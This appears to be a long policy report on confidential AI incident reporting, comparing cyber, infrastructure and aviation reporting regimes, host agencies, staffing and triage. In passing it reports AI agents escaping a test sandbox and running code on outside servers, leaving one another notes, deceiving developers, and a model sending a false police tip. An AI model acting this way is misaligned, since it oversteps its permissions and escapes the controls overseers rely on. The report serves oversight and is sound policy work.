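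Nobody seems to have measured how the lapses affected sharing. Thirty-five business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the act's legal certainty, but they were lobbying for renewal. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange cyber threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have deterred organizations that were new to sharing or considering doing more. Cybersecurity Dive raised the concern that companies that had stopped sharing might not resume under a short extension. If Daniel is right, existing sharing relationships can survive a legal gap for a while, but AI incident reporting has few of them.

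Companies still had doubts about sharing even when the protections were fully in force. *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, describes a review by inspectors general from the intelligence community and six federal departments. They judged sharing under the act "adequate", but companies were still holding back because of competitive and legal concerns, and because they feared "regulatory consequences" if they cooperated with law enforcement.

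The act would also cover only part of an AI incident. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel thinks there is a good argument that its definitions cover much of what AI requires, though he would like Congress to update them. The flaws that the agents exploited at Hugging Face were ordinary cyber threat information. OpenAI's findings about why its agents kept looking for a way out, such as their tendency to keep trying impossible tasks, fit the definitions much less well, and Anthropic's stray visa applications hardly fit at all.

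### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

DHS has an older program for a similar problem. After the September 11 attacks, the government wanted to know where power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure were vulnerable. The private companies that owned most of this infrastructure didn't want to give written details to an agency that might have to release them. In 2002 Congress created a category called Protected Critical Infrastructure Information.

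A company can voluntarily submit information to the Department of Homeland Security and ask in writing for it to be protected. If the department accepts the submission, public-records laws don't apply to the information, regulators can't use it against the company, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison. Prosecutors investigating a crime can still use it.

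Few companies took up the offer at first. In an April 2006 audit, GAO found that DHS had received only about 290 submissions by that January, roughly two years after the program opened. Companies were unsure what information the government needed, how it would be used, who would see it, whether the protections would hold and what they would get in return.

Only some of these doubts were about the law. Even under a better statute, a pipeline company wouldn't have known what information DHS wanted or why. An AI agency could address some of the same doubts before it receives any reports by publishing the questions it wants to answer and naming the offices that will have access to reports.

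### Aviation's reporting system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction for their approach to the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it.

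The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a program for reporting close calls, but pilots and controllers were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which regulates nobody in aviation, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what happened, with contact details on a detachable strip.
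2. Expert analysts read the report and can call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, then removes other identifying details from the report.
4. If the FAA later finds a violation, the reporter can produce the strip as proof of having reported it in time.

The FAA can't use the report in enforcement. It can still investigate using other evidence and find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. TinyFish, a software company that has compared the system with reporting schemes for AI, lists the exceptions as criminal offenses, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. A repeat offender is someone the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to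 the authorities without removing the names.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives around 100,000 reports a year and has taken in more than two million since 1976. NASA issues alerts about hazards, publishes a monthly newsletter and runs a public database of reports with names removed. NASA is not known to have ever revealed a reporter's identity.

AI developers can't copy all of this. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report of a missed altitude could have come from almost anyone. Because there are only five or six frontier developers, a report that agents escaped a test and ran code on 41 servers at a model repository would identify OpenAI even with every name removed. The FAA's waiver is also valuable because the FAA itself controls the main penalty, a license suspension. An AI developer's biggest worry may be a lawsuit or a prosecution, which a safety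 agency can't waive.

The aviation model might work better for individual AI engineers than for their employers. There are thousands of engineers, and one could describe a failed monitor without naming the product. An agency filling NASA's role for AI could also call the engineer with questions before destroying the contact details, so it could learn much more than from an anonymous web form.

### What the AI laws protect

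California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law but lets the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't limit what the recipients can do with a report.

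| Protection | 2015 information-sharing act | DHS protected-information program | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption | Yes | Yes | Little to disclose once names are gone | Yes |
| Limits on regulatory use | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for crimes and accidents | No |
| Preserved privilege | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protection in civil suits | Immunity for sharing | Others can't use the submission directly | No | No |
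| Identifying details | Companies remove personal information | Agency restricts access | NASA removes them | Removed only from the state's annual public report |

SB 53 has these gaps because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, whereas the 2015 act had to give companies a reason to volunteer information. But a duty to report doesn't make developers candid, particularly when the law requires only a "short and plain statement". A developer can comply with a paragraph from which its lawyers have removed anything useful.

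Illinois makes it harder to protect developers who report by involving the Attorney General as well as the emergency management agency. A developer must give its account of a failure directly to the state's chief lawyer. The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep reports confidential, including any trade secrets in them. But the EU AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules on the same developers, and the Act doesn't stop it from using a report to start a case.

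Mandatory reporting can come with stronger protection. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents, exempts the reports it requires from public-records law and limits how regulators can use them. Wiley contrasts this with the Securities and Exchange Commission's reporting rules, which make public companies disclose cyber incidents to everyone and leave them open to lawsuits and enforcement.

### Employees who report

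Employees can report problems that their company won't, but the risk they take is more personal. California's law bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns with the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. The state also keeps employees' reports out of public records.

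These protections apply only to people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that industry critics had sought. An engineer who maintains servers and notices AI agents leaving one another notes might well fall outside the definition. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of law, and a control incident may not violate any law.

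The EU's protection is wider. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office has also run an encrypted channel for anonymous tips since November 2025. However, a report must concern a breach of the Act to qualify for protection, so an engineer with evidence of a dangerous but lawful practice may have none.

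In California, employees and their employers also report to different offices. An employee might write to the Attorney General in June about AI agents escaping, and the company might send the Office of Emergency Services a bland account of the same event in July. Someone has to compare the two reports, but the law allows the offices to share them without requiring it.

### Safe harbors

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbor arrangements to encourage candid, early reports. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggested protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. It also proposed that developers who join voluntarily pay a form of bond in advance, which they would get back in stages for as long as they took part in good faith.

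A pilot program can offer only the protections its sponsor controls. A state office could agree not to use reports in its own enforcement, but it couldn't bind federal prosecutors or stop a customer from suing. Those protections need legislation, some of it from Congress. Waiving a $1 million fine wouldn't encourage much candor, because that amount is small for a frontier developer. Keeping the report out of court would probably encourage more.

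A sensible pilot might start with control incidents that injure nobody. It could require a report within ten days of discovery, as aviation does, and deny protection for deliberate violations, false statements and failures to fix a problem the company has already reported. Under those terms, OpenAI could have reported its agents' first escape in late May and received protection for that report, but not for resuming tests without fixing the problem. This would have given the company a reason to report early and to act on what it had found.

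In its comments on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that developers would take the framework's other duties seriously because they would be liable for severe harms, with no general exemption. This is a reason to keep any safe harbor narrow, because a developer that could escape liability for a disaster by reporting it would have less reason to prevent one. Protecting the report while leaving victims free to sue over the harm avoids most of this problem.

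### When the channel leads to prosecutors

US federal policy is moving toward both more enforcement and more reporting, through overlapping bodies. The Justice Department set up its Super Intelligence Task Force in November 2026 to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI. The task force is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The White House group is designing the disclosure process for developers.

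J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's two leaders, said the department should use its law enforcement tools to "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response". The leaders of the White House body had already warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The White House body discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. Public accounts of the planned channel mention no limit on passing reports to prosecutors.

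On December 3, Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors in a memo how to judge companies that develop or use AI. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that they should ask whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the instructions people gave, the warnings they received and what the AI did. The memo creates no new legal duties, but it gives companies a reason to keep the logs a safety investigator would need, and it makes clear that prosecutors will want to read them. Smalley (2026) notes in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department has said it won't be a "general regulator" of AI but will investigate and prosecute misconduct.

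A safety agency should tell prosecutors about some incidents, such as somebody deliberately using a model to attack a hospital. The Justice Department also has a policy of leniency toward companies that voluntarily disclose their own crimes, cooperate and fix the problem. But a company that tells the White House about a misbehaving agent can't be sure its report counts as such a disclosure, and may not think it has committed a crime at all.

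The White House could reduce the uncertainty with a written rule listing the cases in which reports may go to prosecutors, such as deliberate wrongdoing, false statements or an imminent threat to life. The 2015 act already has such a list for cyber information, although it is fairly long and includes computer fraud. The task force's 120-day window to settle how the government should handle AI runs until mid-February 2027, so it still has time to adopt a rule. A later administration could withdraw the rule, which makes it weaker than a statute, but companies would at least know the terms when they reported.

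### Keeping stored reports safe

Legal promises of confidentiality do little good if somebody steals the reports. In January 2024 hackers broke into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where chemical plants had filed their security plans, assessments of their vulnerabilities, and personal details of people the government was screening for terrorist ties. The hackers got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti, four days after CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices.

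CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, and said that the files were encrypted and that the hackers could not access the keys. It still treated the intrusion as a major incident because of how many people and plants might be affected. It notified the plants in June, five months after the intrusion.

The law authorizing the chemical program expired in July 2023, so the agency had stopped collecting this information six months before the break-in, but it kept the old files online. An AI agency could avoid this by setting a date for deleting each report or moving it to a system with no internet connection.

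A stored AI incident report could be just as attractive to attackers. A full account of the OpenAI escape would describe the route out of the sandbox and might reveal which of the company's 956 exposed secrets still worked. The agency doesn't need all of that in its main database, so it could keep a summary there and either leave the working exploit with the developer, under a duty to preserve it, or store it in a separate system open to a few technical staff. SB 53 similarly limits access to developers' assessments of risk from internal use to state staff with a specific need to know.

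### What secrecy costs

The main objection to confidentiality is that it can hide failures from people with a right to know about them. Voters can't judge whether a law works if they never see the reports, and someone harmed by an AI system may need a report to prove the harm in court. Confidentiality can also protect the agency, because nobody outside will know if it received a warning and did nothing.

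The agency could delay publication rather than forbid it, keeping a report secret until the developer has fixed the flaw and then releasing it after a set period. This suits technical details that are dangerous only while others can exploit them. It does less to encourage candor, because a company's lawyers will worry about a damaging admission whether it comes out now or in a year.

Agencies can also publish summaries without names, as California must do every year, which can show the public which kinds of failure are common. But there are so few developers that a summary has to be vague to conceal anyone's identity, and it may then not help an engineer at another company. It may be better to give developers' safety staff a detailed version under a duty of confidentiality and the public a shorter one.

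CIRCIA takes a third approach and protects the report but not the facts in it. Someone suing a company can't obtain the report it sent to CISA, or drafts written solely to prepare it. Reporting doesn't change the court's access to the company's logs, emails and witnesses. This is probably the best model for AI, because it removes the penalty for writing a candid report without giving the company a new defense.

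It does rely on the injured person knowing there is something to sue over. Someone the Philadelphia police suspected because of the false tip from Anthropic's model would have had no reason to ask the company for its logs. A law that keeps reports confidential therefore needs a separate duty to tell the people affected, with its own deadline.

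## Choosing the host agency and hiring technical staff

Confidentiality may persuade a company to send a candid report, but the agency still needs staff who can understand it. Their expertise matters most under laws like California's, which set few technical rules and mainly require developers to disclose information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If so, oversight depends heavily on whether staff in an emergency office or a banking department can tell from a few paragraphs that something has gone badly wrong.

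### The skills an agency needs

Few people have all the knowledge that a serious report calls for. An agency that had received the full story of the Hugging Face breach would have needed most of these skills:

- Model evaluation. People who test models for a living know which behavior is ordinary and which is new, and they can try to reproduce it. An evaluator would have been the likeliest person to ask how hard OpenAI's test questions were, which turned out to be one of the better clues.
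- Reading agent logs. Hugging Face's log held more than 17,000 actions. An analyst has to put them in order, tell one agent from another, and compare what an agent wrote about its reasons with what it did.
- Security forensics. These specialists work out how an intruder got in, what it could reach and whether it is still there. They also preserve the chain of custody, a record of who has handled each log or machine, so that the evidence holds up later.
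- Biology or other subject knowledge. If a model has given somebody instructions for growing a pathogen, a software engineer can't tell whether they would work. An agency needs this knowledge rarely but urgently, so a list of experts with security clearances who have agreed to be on call may be enough.
- Law. Lawyers judge whether the event met the reporting threshold, whom the agency may tell and what it can ask for next.

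In-Q-Tel warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. In the meantime, someone has to decide whether to shut the system down or keep it running and monitor it. An evaluator and a forensics specialist need to work together on that decision.

NIST distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by their misuse or malfunction, and the two kinds of incident require staff with different skills. Security specialists can handle most attacks, but they are much less prepared for something like Anthropic's stray visa applications. An agency that recruits only from cybersecurity will therefore be poorly equipped to handle the newest incidents.

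### Possible hosts

Most governments that have set up AI reporting so far have added it to an existing office. The table compares the main types of host. The ratings are rough judgments, and trust in particular can change quickly.

| Host | Expertise | Trust of industry | Legal powers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency office (California) | Strong on disasters and hacking, new to AI models | Untested | Receives mandatory reports; the Attorney General seeks fines | Answers to the governor |
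| Financial regulator (New York) | Strong on supervision and cyber reports from banks | Developers may expect enforcement | Receives mandatory reports from 2027 | Answers to the governor, but has experience of resisting the firms it oversees |
| Standards body (NIST's AI center) | Strong on testing models | High | None over developers; works by agreement | Doesn't enforce, but also promotes US industry |
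| Cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Strong on intrusions, thin on AI | Was high, now damaged | Mostly voluntary until the CIRCIA rule takes effect | Politically exposed |
| Intelligence or defense body (NSA) | Strong on foreign hackers and secure systems | Mixed | Wide powers abroad, few over US developers | Hard for outsiders to check |
| AI regulator (EU AI Office) | Growing, specific to AI models | Wary, because it can fine | Strongest of the group | Part of the European Commission |
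| Research institute (UK AI Security Institute) | Strongest on testing frontier models | High | None; developers give access voluntarily | Part of a ministry that also promotes AI |

California runs its reporting portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the state emergency office's (Cal OES) page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The center is well suited to handling a report of stolen model weights, but less clearly suited to handling a report that a model deceived its developers during testing. New York made a more unexpected choice in its Department of Financial Services, which has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017. The department therefore knows how to run a reporting system, even if it has to learn how to interpret reports about AI.

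In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports and weighed NIST against CISA as the host. They preferred NIST because it sets standards without enforcing them and already works closely with companies, so it could play the neutral role that NASA plays in aviation. NIST also had experience analyzing reports through its National Vulnerability Database. CISA ran several reporting systems, but Croxton and colleagues saw no reason to believe it could handle harms such as algorithmic discrimination or AI assistance with biological weapons.

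That argument has mostly held up, though NIST isn't entirely neutral. In its plan for fiscal year 2027, NIST (2026) said it would expand the AI center partly to advance America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Staff with that goal might hesitate to publish a warning that embarrassed an American company competing with a Chinese one. NIST also relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models. A regulator can demand answers, but developers tell it less voluntarily.

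An intelligence agency is well suited to receive reports that involve foreign spies or classified systems, and it would probably store them more securely than anyone else. But its secrecy makes it a poor main recipient, because most people who need a warning about a misbehaving AI agent have no security clearance.

The White House has so far divided the work among several agencies. Its June 2026 executive order on advanced AI gave tasks to the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, acting through NSA, CISA and others, according to DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and research.

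### Staff, budgets and pay

CISA had about 2,200 employees in June 2026, but few of them work on AI. NIST's AI center has the most relevant job but very little money. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of the U.S. House, put the center's latest allocation at $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. NIST gave the figure as $11 million and planned to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the center's operating budget at $15 million and argued that even this was too little for its existing tasks, which include tracking AI progress and developing standards.

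In July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Representative Jay Obernolte cited the incident as a reason to fund the center urgently. FedScoop reported that he had offered an amendment to give the center $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could say how much the center would need. The panel's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment. Money was therefore politically available, but Congress had no estimate of the work.

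Figures for the other hosts are less complete. The European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but most of them had jobs other than reading incident reports. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff that year and about £66 million a year in funding. It advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, far above normal civil service pay. California and New York don't appear to have published how many people will read AI reports, and the NSA's staffing and budget are classified.

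Ordinary US federal pay scales stop a little below $200,000 a year, while frontier developers offer experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. Croxton and colleagues estimated that their reporting hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They took the lower figure from the initial funding of NIST's AI institute and based the upper one loosely on the budget for CIRCIA, rather than adding up the cost of the hub's own work.

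### CISA's losses since 2025

The case for CISA as a host rested partly on the staff and relationships it already had. But its staff fell by about 28 percent in 2025, from about 3,300 in January to 2,389 in December, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* gives a figure of 2,200 for June 2026, which would bring the loss to a third.

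Many of the people who left were ones an incident-reporting office would need. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reported that more than a dozen senior leaders had left by June 2025, and that many of CISA's meetings with industry had stopped after the Secretary of Homeland Security closed a partnership council in March. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) found that CISA never replaced its chief AI officer after she left in 2025. CISA also did not get initial access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials, although other agencies did. One industry source told Axios that companies now had more trouble knowing whom to share threat intelligence with.

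More staff left during a DHS shutdown in 2026. Acting Director Nick Andersen told Congress that CISA had 1,000 vacancies and had sent about 60 percent of its workforce home. Six members of a highly technical team that hunts for intruders and responds to incidents resigned in one day, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*. The same number of resignations could leave an AI reporting office with no analysts, since it might have only six.

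Nobody has measured how these losses affected the handling of incident reports. In January 2026 Andersen's predecessor, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress that "we have the staff that we need", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios reported that some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts, and Axios's accounts of the damage come largely from unnamed sources and former officials. In August 2026 House Democrats asked GAO to investigate, conceding that "little is known" about the effects (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). The claim that companies have lost their contacts is plausible, because company staff usually take a sensitive problem to someone they know before filling in a form.

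CISA is now trying to rebuild. Andersen announced in March 2026 that it would hire more than 300 people. Six months later, roughly 250 were close to joining (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*) but still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, thinks CISA needs about 600 new hires, The Record reported. Yet the administration's 2027 budget would cut 766 jobs there by Axios' count, or nearly 900 by the House Democrats'. A candidate who also has an offer from an AI company would reasonably wonder whether the CISA job will still exist in a year.

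CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, pointed out that the June 2026 executive order gave CISA a larger role in responding to AI-enabled attacks just as the president proposed cutting its funding by $707 million.

CISA is not mainly looking for specialists either. Geller's *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (2026) quotes Andersen as wanting "people that can pivot from day to day". He was talking about advisers to infrastructure operators, and he may be right about them. Applying the same preference to hiring for AI incidents would be a mistake, because the scarce skill there is knowing one kind of system very well.

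### DHS's special hiring system

In 2014, Congress tried to address the problem of government pay by letting DHS create its own personnel system for cybersecurity, outside the normal federal grades. The Cybersecurity Talent Management System went live in November 2021. It offers higher pay and a simpler application, and it tests applicants' aptitude instead of their credentials.

DHS aimed to fill 150 jobs through its cyber talent program in the first fiscal year. With a month to go, it had hired four people, according to internal documents cited in Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022). Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) reported that the total had reached 80 by April 2023. About a decade after Congress approved the program, DHS had made 345 offers, which resulted in 189 employees, according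 to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*.

DHS took seven years to open the system and six more months to make the first hire. Hysen, the department's chief information officer, admitted that both the launch and the early hiring had been too slow. He still wanted to expand the system but told a House hearing that it was "not going to be the answer for every position", according to FedManager's *Filling Critical Cyber Jobs Focus of House Hearing*.

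An AI office can't wait that long, because New York's developers begin reporting in January 2027 and a new personnel system on DHS's timetable would not make its first hire until mid-2034. A legislature that wants special pay for AI analysts would do better to extend a system that already works than to authorize a new one. It should also fund recruiters and clearance staff, since even an agency that can offer higher salaries loses candidates who have to wait months to start.

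### The retention payments

CISA also paid its experts extra to stay, through an incentive program it started in 2015. A 2025 audit by the DHS inspector general found that CISA paid more than $138 million in incentives from fiscal year 2020 through 2024 but kept no records of who received them and how much each person got, according to The Record's *DHS inspector general: CISA mismanaged multimillion-dollar employee incentives program*.

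FedManager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA* reported that at least 240 ineligible people in a support office received between $21,000 and $25,000 a year. The auditors also found that CISA had paid $1.4 million to 348 people who weren't entitled to it. According to MeriTalk, the auditors blamed managers for widening the eligibility rules without writing accompanying procedures and for putting nobody in charge centrally, and they faulted DHS for giving too little guidance.

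The $1.4 million is about 1 percent of the total. The payments to the support office matter more. If all 240 people received them in the same year, they cost $5 million to $6 million, or about a fifth of what the program spent in an average year. CISA's staff told Cybersecurity Dive that the audit lacked context and could give the administration an excuse to end a vital program. The administration ended the program in December 2025, when it covered nearly half of CISA's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025).

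The auditors had criticized the program partly because bad management risked driving real experts away. Ending the program took the extra pay away from those experts too. An AI office could protect its own pay supplement by limiting it to named posts, recording every payment and checking each year whether recipients stay longer than other staff. GAO has urged the same kind of checking across government, because agencies know too little about which of their efforts help them recruit and keep cyber staff.

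### How many analysts?

To get a sense of the scale of the work, suppose an agency receives 400 reports a year and spends eight hours on each, reading it, calling the reporter, looking for related reports and writing up the result. Suppose also that 5 percent of the reports need another 300 hours each of technical analysis.

400 × 8 = 3,200 hours for the first look

20 × 300 = 6,000 hours for the serious cases

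That makes 9,200 hours. An analyst works about 1,700 hours a year after holidays, leave and training, so the agency needs 5.4 analysts. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Scenario | Reports a year | Share needing 300 more hours | Total hours | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 400 | 5% | 9,200 | 5.4 |
| Fewer serious cases | 400 | 1% | 4,400 | 2.6 |
| More serious cases | 400 | 10% | 15,200 | 8.9 |
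| Current state thresholds | 10 | 50% | 1,580 | 0.9 |
| A thousand control incidents | 1,000 | 5% | 23,000 | 13.5 |
| Eleven reports a day all year | 4,000 | 5% | 92,000 | 54.1 |

The share of serious cases affects staffing more than it seems to. In the base case, each extra percentage point adds 1,200 hours of work, which is most of one analyst's time. Doubling the time for the first look adds only about two analysts.

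The worst problem, which averages also obscure, is that reports come in bursts, as the companies' own disclosures did in the summer of 2026. Six analysts can supply 850 hours a month, and the base case uses about 767 of them. If reports triple for a single month, the work takes 2,300 hours and the team falls 1,450 hours behind. With only 83 spare hours a month after that, it needs about 17 months to clear the backlog. Eight analysts would clear the same burst in just over three months, and ten in about six weeks.

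The range of skills needed is another reason for a bigger team. A team of six analysts might include only one person who can read agent logs, and that person will sometimes be away. One person would also need about nine weeks to do three hundred hours of work, which is too long if an agent is still active, so several people have to set aside their other work for an urgent case.

Ten analysts therefore look like a reasonable minimum for a national office with a threshold like the federal definition of a control incident. If each cost $300,000 a year including benefits and equipment, the team would cost $3 million a year. That is tiny by federal standards but more than a quarter of the current budget of NIST's AI center. A state that expects ten reports a year can't justify such a team on its own.

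### Ways to get the expertise

Higher pay is the most direct remedy, and the UK institute's salaries suggest that a government can go well beyond its usual pay scales. Governments won't match what frontier developers offer, but they can offer work that people can't do elsewhere, such as seeing failures from every company instead of just one. Some people will accept a large pay cut for that, at least for a few years.

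Borrowing people from industry is faster. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* says its AI center will take in experts through federal hiring, guest-researcher arrangements and other routes. But almost everyone with recent experience of frontier models got it at one of the five or six companies that will be sending in the reports. An engineer on leave from OpenAI might go easy on an OpenAI report, and would learn a competitor's weaknesses from an Anthropic one. The conflict is worse if the engineer holds stock in a private company, since that stock may be hard to sell and worth far more than a government salary.

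Agencies usually handle conflicts of interest through recusal, which keeps people out of cases in which they have an interest. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to work on matters that affect their own finances. But a secondee from an AI company who must avoid reports about both the employer and its competitors could read almost none of them. Secondees would be more useful for training analysts, building tools and writing the questions on the reporting form. The agency could recruit its analysts from universities, independent testing groups and former staff of AI developers who have sold their shares. Some of these recruits will also have ties to the companies, so the agency should publish its rules on conflicts.

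A less obvious conflict of interest arises when an analyst hopes to work for a developer next year and so has a reason not to annoy it. Government and developers hire from the same small field. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to carry out California's law, one of the report's 13 writers had gone to work for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and one of its five advisers had joined OpenAI. These moves were not improper, and the state probably gained someone who knows the law well. A ban on joining a company within, say, a year of handling its reports would help, although each such rule also puts off some good applicants.

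Contractors are most useful for short surges of work. An agency can sign a contract in advance with a forensics firm, which then sends people within days of an incident. The agency has to check who the firm's other clients are, because a company that investigates intrusions for the government may do the same for OpenAI. And if contractors do all the difficult analysis, the agency's own staff never learn how to do it, and the agency loses that knowledge when the contractors leave.

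An agency will need AI tools to keep up with 17,000-line logs. Halving the time for the first look would save 1,600 hours in the base case, about one analyst's work, while halving the time for deep analysis would save 3,000. A misbehaving agent's log may contain text that another model will treat as instructions. The agency may also end up using a developer's model to judge that developer's own failure. It could run models from at least two developers, or an open-weight model on its own machines, and have people check a sample of the reports that the tools marked as unimportant.

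The federal government is also trying to hire more technical staff. The June 2026 order gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand hiring for cybersecurity specialists in the US Tech Force, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That should help with forensics but does little for model evaluation. A planned information-sharing center for the AI industry could pool some of the companies' knowledge, but it had no timeline when Andersen described the plans to Cybersecurity Dive.

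Sharing experts between agencies is probably the best option for the states and a good one for the federal government. One team of ten to fifteen people at NIST's AI center could analyze reports for CISA, the White House's disclosure process, California, New York and Illinois, while each recipient kept its own legal duties. The team would see enough cases to get good at the work, and developers would explain each failure to only one set of engineers. The main drawback is that if a later administration cut the center, as this one cut CISA, every state would lose its analysts at once. Each state should therefore keep at least one or two technical people of its own.

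SB 53 already allows California to pass reports to the federal government, so the state could start soon. It would first need a written agreement, because its exemption from public-records requests doesn't bind a federal agency and developers will want to know who else can read a report before they send it.

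## Sorting reports and finding patterns in them

Even an agency with ten good analysts has to decide which reports they read closely and which can wait. It could do this triage in five steps:

1. Check completeness. Staff confirm that the report gives the date, the model, what happened, somebody to call and whether the agent is still running. State laws ask for so little that many reports will fail this check. Staff should phone the developer for the missing facts but carry on with the next step in the meantime.
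2. Score severity. An analyst rates how much harm the event did, how much it could have done and how reliable the account is.
3. Match against earlier reports. Staff or software look for other accounts of the same event and for similar events elsewhere. A match can raise the score. One failed monitor is probably a maintenance problem, but four at four companies in a month may have a common cause.
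4. Assign to an analyst. One named person becomes responsible for the report until the agency closes it, and the developer gets that person's phone number.
5. Escalate. If the score is high enough, the analyst calls a duty officer, who can bring in specialists or go to the head of the agency the same day.

The order can't be rigid. If an agent is still active, whoever opens the report should go straight to the fifth step.

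Severity is the hardest part of sorting to judge, because the events that matter most may not have done any harm yet. If OpenAI had told an agency in late May about its agents' messages and internet access, the report would have scored close to zero on a scale that measured damage and been given the lowest priority.

NIST, NSA and CISA ask each company to set its own severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and they leave a common scale to future work. They say the scores should take into account what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. Until a common scale exists, one developer may call an incident "moderate" that another would call "severe", so the agency will have to score every report itself.

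CISA already scores ordinary cyber incidents from 0 to 100. The factors in its formula include how much an incident disrupts services, what information the victim lost, how hard recovery will be and who the attacker seems to be. Many of these would also apply to AI incidents, but the formula doesn't account for whether an AI system deceived the people supervising it.

For now, a few yes-or-no questions would probably be enough to sort reports. Is the agent still running? Did it get past more than one control? Did it reach a system outside the company, or obtain credentials nobody gave it? Could it have copied its own weights? Under the federal guidance, companies should pay particular attention to routes by which agents could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored, so a yes to the last question should send the report to the duty officer whatever the other answers are. The late-May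 report would have had at least two yes answers, which should be reason enough for an analyst to phone OpenAI that day.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports, and 10 of them describe something serious. It screens them with a checklist or an AI model that catches 90 percent of the serious reports and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest.

10 × 0.9 = 9 serious reports flagged

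990 × 0.1 = 99 other reports flagged

9 ÷ (9 + 99) = 8.3 percent

Only about one flag in twelve is real, even though the screen is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds of report. The ordinary reports outnumber the serious ones 99 to 1, so a modest error rate among them produces far more flags than the serious reports do. Statisticians call the share of serious reports the base rate. If the base rate is *p*, the screen catches a share *s* of serious reports and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then:

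share of flags that are real = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to some other made-up cases, each with 1,000 reports.

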